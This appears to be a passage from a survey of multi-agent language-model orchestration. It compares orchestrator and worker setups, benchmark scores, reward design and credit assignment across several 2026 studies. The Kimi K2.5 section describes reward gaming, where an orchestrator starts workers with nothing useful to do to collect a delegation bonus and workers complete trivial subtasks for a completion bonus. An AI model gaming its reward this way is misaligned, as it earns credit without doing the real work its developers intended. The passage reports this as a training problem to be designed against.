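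With long reasoning, replacing the smallest workers with the largest gained one question. Without it, the same change gained nine.

One question asked for a line of dialogue from an online video. Without long reasoning, the orchestrator called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. Larger workers would not have fixed this. With long reasoning, the orchestrator noticed that the tool was missing and found the line with one web search.

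In Żywot and colleagues' experiments, the orchestrator's reasoning helped a lot, but its size didn't clearly help. When every agent could reason at length and the workers were 8B models, the 8B orchestrator scored 24.8% and the 32B orchestrator 21.2%. The paper concludes that performance depends mainly on the orchestrator's capacity, and that planning rather than execution holds such systems back, which is broader than these results support.

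### Did the workers help?

The researchers also compared the 8B team with single agents that had the same tools. The orchestrator and the single agents could all reason at length.

| Test | Single 8B agent | 8B team | Single 32B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
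| MuSiQue, linked facts | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Average time per question | 24.8 s | 8.5 s | 34.3 s |

The team beat the larger model only on AIME, by 6 problems out of 60, and its orchestrator never called a worker on that test. On GPQA, the orchestrator made 5 calls for 198 questions. Dividing the work therefore can't explain the team's large gains over the single 8B agent on these two tests.

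The team's memory is a better explanation. The single agent rereads its whole history at every turn, while the orchestrator gets a short prompt with the question, its plan and a brief record of its actions. Without this memory, the team's score fell from 55.0% to 36.7% on AIME and from 58.6% to 50.5% on GPQA. On GAIA and MuSiQue, where the orchestrator did use its workers, the team answered only about two more questions per test than the single 8B agent.

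The short prompts also help explain the team's speed. Long reasoning by the orchestrator added just 0.6 seconds per question, because it cut the average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1. Long reasoning by the workers added 6.1 seconds and raised the GAIA score only from 12.7% to 15.8%. A single agent with the same memory might be as fast, but the researchers didn't test one.

### Planning or synthesis?

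Even the GAIA result doesn't show that planning was the weak point. The orchestrator planned the work, read the replies and wrote the final answer, and it could reason at length at every stage, so the gain of about 10 points could have come from better plans, better synthesis or both.

To find out, an experiment could use a separate planner and manager, keep the workers the same, and test all four combinations of a weak and a strong model in the two roles. The scores below are invented:

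| | Weak manager | Strong manager |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 13 | 14 |
| Strong planner | 16 | 23 |

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) divides credit between planners and workers by averaging the gain from upgrading one role over both versions of the other. The same method here gives the planner ½[(16 − 13) + (23 − 14)] = 6 points and the manager ½[(14 − 13) + (23 − 16)] = 4 points, which together make up the whole increase from 13 to 23. A developer who tested each upgrade alone would have seen gains of only 3 points for the planner and 1 point for the manager, and might have given up on both.

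Żywot and colleagues could run a version of this without new models by allowing long reasoning only while the orchestrator plans, or only while it writes the final answer. *EO-Agents* (2026) shows that such designs are practical by testing all eight ways to assign two models to three roles in a system that proposes and judges scientific hypotheses.

Experiments that vary the planner and the manager separately are hard to find, but several come close. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* upgraded planners and workers in five domains and found that neither role was more important in all five. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) enlarged the model in one role at a time and found that enlarging the planner helped most. Its fitted measure of improvement with size was 16.0 for the planner alone, 15.6 for all the roles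 together and 5.6 for the memory manager. But that memory manager stores and retrieves information; it does not combine workers' answers.

A better manager also appears to help when the plan stays the same. Lee and colleagues kept the same eight attempts at each question and replaced only the model that combined them. A stronger model generally raised the scores. On one set of web-search questions, it got more right than the number for which at least one of the eight attempts was correct, so it must have produced some correct answers from attempts that were all wrong. This fits SwarmBench's tentative finding that orchestrators are weakest at aggregation, and it casts doubt on "limited by planning" as a general rule.

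Other studies upgrade the lead agent as a whole. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), every worker used a model called Luna. Changing the lead from Luna to the stronger Terra raised the team's reward by 20.9%, and changing it to the even stronger Sol raised it another 15.4%, for a total gain of about 40%. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), capable managers more than doubled the success rate of a small worker that operates a computer, while weak managers added little. Stronger workers generally helped too.

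A strong lead might help simply by solving much of the task and putting the solution in its briefs. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* tested this by using the same model as manager and worker, and the team still did better than the single agent. So the lead is a sensible first role to give a stronger model, though it's unclear whether the benefit comes from better plans or better synthesis.

### One score for many decisions

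In most of the systems described so far, developers use prompts to tell the agents how to coordinate. They can also train a model to coordinate with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This is difficult with a team because the team usually gets one score for its final answer, and developers have to use that score to train the planner, the workers and the manager.

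Suppose the planner for the list of twelve numbers passes the original question on unchanged. The final answer is wrong and the score is 0, although only the planner made a mistake. If the numbers happen to be in a favorable order, the same bad plan leads to the right answer, and training rewards it.

A common training method called GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, so the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a training signal of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.6. In the basic version, every step of an attempt gets the same signal, including the mistakes in a successful attempt and the good decisions in a failed one. Over many attempts, good plans still get a higher average signal because they succeed more often, but learning takes more attempts than if each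 decision had its own score.

### Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm

Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to act as an orchestrator, and describes the method in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The resulting feature, Agent Swarm, can start up to 100 workers, and its successor in Kimi K2.6 can start up to 300.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and used fixed earlier versions of the model as workers. Training treated the workers' replies as outside information, like the contents of a web page. It therefore didn't have to assign the workers credit for the final score, and the orchestrator didn't have to keep adjusting to workers that were also changing. This solves only part of the credit problem, because the orchestrator still both plans the work and combines the results, and one score covers both tasks.

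The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards starting workers, and r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that workers complete. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

The bonus for starting workers prevents what Moonshot calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator does everything itself in sequence. Suppose that early in training the orchestrator succeeds 30% of the time alone and 25% of the time with workers, because it still delegates badly. If it were rewarded only for success, it would learn to stop delegating before it became good at delegation. A bonus of 0.1 raises the average reward for delegating to 0.35, above the 0.30 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps practising delegation.

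But an orchestrator could collect that bonus by starting workers with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The bonus for completed subtasks reduces the incentive to do this, but workers can earn it by completing trivial subtasks. Moonshot therefore gradually reduces the weights of both bonuses to zero, so that only the result counts by the end of training.

Moonshot also limits each run by its critical steps instead of its total steps. At each stage, this measure adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest worker. Suppose the orchestrator spends one step dividing a 40-step job among four workers. An even split uses 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps, but if one worker gets 31 steps and the others get 3 each, the job uses 32. The limit therefore favours even splits. It doesn't discourage duplicated work, because a fifth worker that repeats another's ten steps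 adds no critical steps, even though the user pays for it.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 alone | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, hard web searches | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, tables of facts from the web | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test of large jobs | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp shrinks to 3.5 points when the single agent can discard its history to free up context, which raises its score to 74.9. The gain on Moonshot's own test may be less general than it looks, because that test includes downloading many files and reading large sets of documents, and Moonshot trained the orchestrator on similar work.

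The speed results are stronger. On WideSearch, the swarm reached the same score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its advantage grew as the target score rose. On its product site, Kimi, Moonshot reports an 80% reduction in running time in internal tests. Shorter running times do not necessarily mean lower costs.

These gains most likely come from better division of the work, because the workers search in parallel and each has its own context. It is harder to say how much the training contributed, because Moonshot compares the swarm with a single agent rather than with a swarm led by an untrained orchestrator.

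SwarmBench, an outside test, gives some reason for doubt. Kimi K2.5 averaged 32.8, just below Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi came second to GPT-5.4 on software failures and the treasure hunt, but scored only 36.5 on batch download, where DeepSeek V3.2 scored 79.5. It also ran more workers at once than any other model, so its tendency to delegate seems to have carried over better than its skill at delegating. SwarmBench used different software and other companies' models as workers, which may have put Kimi at a disadvantage.

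### Workers made to order

In AOrchestra, the system that counted the zodiac figures, the orchestrator builds a worker for each subtask by choosing its instructions, context, tools and model. It could give a simple lookup to a cheap model with a search tool, and a calculation to a stronger model that can run code.

Ruan and colleagues first tested it without training. The table shows the results with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, alongside the best of the other systems using the same model.

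| Test | Best other system | AOrchestra |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 66.1% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 34.3% | 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 64.0% | 82.0% |

The paper's text reports a 64.29-point gain on Terminal-Bench, but the scores differ by 18.57. AOrchestra didn't always win with other models. A simple coding agent using DeepSeek V3.2 repaired 84% of the software problems, while AOrchestra with DeepSeek workers repaired 76%. AOrchestra cost $0.79 per GAIA question, about 11 times as much as a basic single agent that scored 49.1%, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

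To find out whether a model could learn the orchestrator's role, the researchers replaced Gemini as orchestrator with the much weaker Qwen3 8B and kept Gemini as the worker. The GAIA score fell to 57.0%. They then trained the small model on 2,000 recorded runs with Gemini as orchestrator, and the score rose to 68.5%. The trained model may have learned to divide tasks better, but it also made 56% more attempts, and the cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68.

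These results suggest that the choice of worker model can matter a lot. With Gemini workers, changing the orchestrator from the untrained Qwen3 8B to Gemini raised the GAIA score by 23 points. With a Gemini orchestrator, changing the workers from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemini raised it by 19. One likely reason workers mattered less in the experiments by Żywot and colleagues is that each worker produced a single response per call, whereas an AOrchestra worker could take up to 50 steps and had to make many decisions itself.

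The orchestrator can also learn to choose models more economically. Another model rewrote the orchestrator's prompt over five rounds, using records of accuracy and cost. With a mixed pool of workers, the GAIA score rose from 72.1% to 75.2% and the cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The higher score amounts to a gain of only five questions, and using Gemini for every worker still gave the best result.

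### Learning when not to delegate

In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a single 7B model to decide whether to split a task, how to split it, and which model should handle each piece. It could choose among nine commercial models, from the inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Claude Opus 4.6. It could also answer a question itself or pass it whole to one of them.

The model first learned from 61,201 recorded runs in which a stronger orchestrator had answered correctly. It then trained by reinforcement learning on 2,976 questions that the stronger orchestrator had got wrong. A correct answer earned 1 − 0.1c, where c is the cost of the run on a scale from 0 to 1, and a wrong answer earned at most 0.1 for a well-formed plan. A correct answer therefore earned at least 0.9, even at the highest cost, and always scored above a wrong one.

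In the last version, Cui and colleagues addressed the credit problem by scoring each turn separately. They compared a turn with similar turns in other attempts at the same question, and added small rewards or penalties for things like the format of the plan. They tested the system after each stage of training:

| Stage | Average score on 13 tests | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.1% | $0.18 |
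| Trained on recorded runs | 61.3% | $0.17 |
| Reinforcement learning, one score per run | 74.5% | $0.16 |
| Attempts that branch from a shared beginning | 76.0% | $0.17 |
| Separate credit for each turn | 77.0% | $0.10 |

These results include a comparison with an untrained orchestrator, which the Kimi results lack, and they are good evidence that training can teach the role. The first two stages of training produced 26.4 of the 28.9 points gained, so a single shared score was enough for most of the improvement, despite the credit problem. Separate credit for each turn added only one point but cut the cost by 41%.

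The strongest competing system, AgentOrchestra, averaged about 66% and cost $1.21 per question. Cui and colleagues describe Uno-Orchestra's lead as roughly 16%, which is a relative gain, equal to about 11 percentage points. AgentOrchestra was slightly ahead on GAIA and software repair, where tasks take many steps. Uno-Orchestra had its largest leads on competition mathematics, programming problems and hard science questions, which one model can usually answer alone. Its advantage therefore probably comes more from choosing a suitable model and leaving questions whole than from dividing them better.

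The choice of model had a large effect on cost. During training, the researchers gave the orchestrator only labels for the models, such as "worker 1", and reassigned the labels for each task. When they trained a version that was given the models' names, accuracy rose by less than a point in each subject area, but the cost per question rose from $0.16 to $0.82.

Even so, Uno-Orchestra may not be using its workers well. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5, one of the nine workers, scores 96.1% on the 2025 AIME and 87.6% on the hardest part of GPQA by itself. Uno-Orchestra scored 66.5% on its AIME questions and 69.2% on its GPQA questions. The question sets and settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that giving every hard question to one strong worker could do better. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) describes a design with the right controls, including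 a strong model alone, a cheap model alone, and a router that picks one of the two without dividing the task.

Another objection is that a model which learns to plan and choose workers together may depend on the workers it trained with. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) argues that such a model needs retraining whenever the pool changes. In its design, the planner divides the task without knowing which workers are available, and a separate matcher assigns the pieces. Cui and colleagues' anonymous labels reduce the problem, because the orchestrator can't memorise which name is best.

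### Lessons from past runs

An orchestrator can also learn without changing the model. Gao and colleagues built SwarmExp, which uses a language model to turn records of earlier SwarmBench runs into notes for the orchestrator. The notes include general workflows, short practical tips, and "model cards" that describe how well each worker model did on each kind of task.

| Task | GPT-5.4 without notes | GPT-5.4 with notes |
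|---|---|---|
| Questions about many documents | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| Causes of software failures | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| Long survey articles | 48.2 | 54.7 |
| Tables of facts from the web | 38.7 | 41.6 |

The average gain was 4.0 points. Removing the model cards lowered the score by 2.5 points on average, removing the tips by 1.8 and removing the workflows by 1.2, so the largest part of the benefit seems to come from choosing better models for the workers. The improvement on survey articles may also reflect better synthesis, but the notes change planning, delegation and aggregation together, so we can't separate their effects using these scores.

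Notes from GPT-5.4's runs also raised other orchestrators' scores in 14 of 16 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 10.9 points on survey articles. This method avoids the expense of training, but the earlier runs still cost money, and the notes take up space in the orchestrator's context. The main weakness of the evidence is that the notes came from the same benchmark used to test them. They may contain advice that suits those 50-problem tasks and few others.

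### Has training replaced prompting?

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicted in August 2025 that training would replace elaborate prompts as the way to coordinate agents. Its main argument was that training had already made it unnecessary to tell models to "think step by step". Epoch AI expected the same to happen to prompts that fix each agent's role and the number of workers, because an agent in the middle of a task has more information about what the task needs than a developer who wrote the rules beforehand. It also expected AI companies to use part of their growing computing budgets for this kind of training, and said major announcements within a year or two wouldn't be surprising.

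The announcement came within six months, with Kimi K2.5. Uno-Orchestra then showed a large gain from training with the workers unchanged, which supports Epoch AI's claim that models can learn to coordinate.

Prompted coordination is still used, however. Cursor's coding system relies on separate planners and workers with rules about what each may do, and SwarmExp improved a strong orchestrator by only adding text to its context. On SwarmBench, GPT-5.4 did far better than Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had trained specifically to run a swarm. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.4 for similar work, but the result could also mean that general ability still matters more than special training.

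Epoch AI also thought that most economically valuable tasks could be split into parts that share little context, though it admitted that the true fraction was unknown. Anthropic's later experience with its customers suggests otherwise for many products. As models improved, some of the elaborate prompts became unnecessary, as Epoch AI had expected, but in those cases Anthropic advised replacing the team of agents with a single agent.
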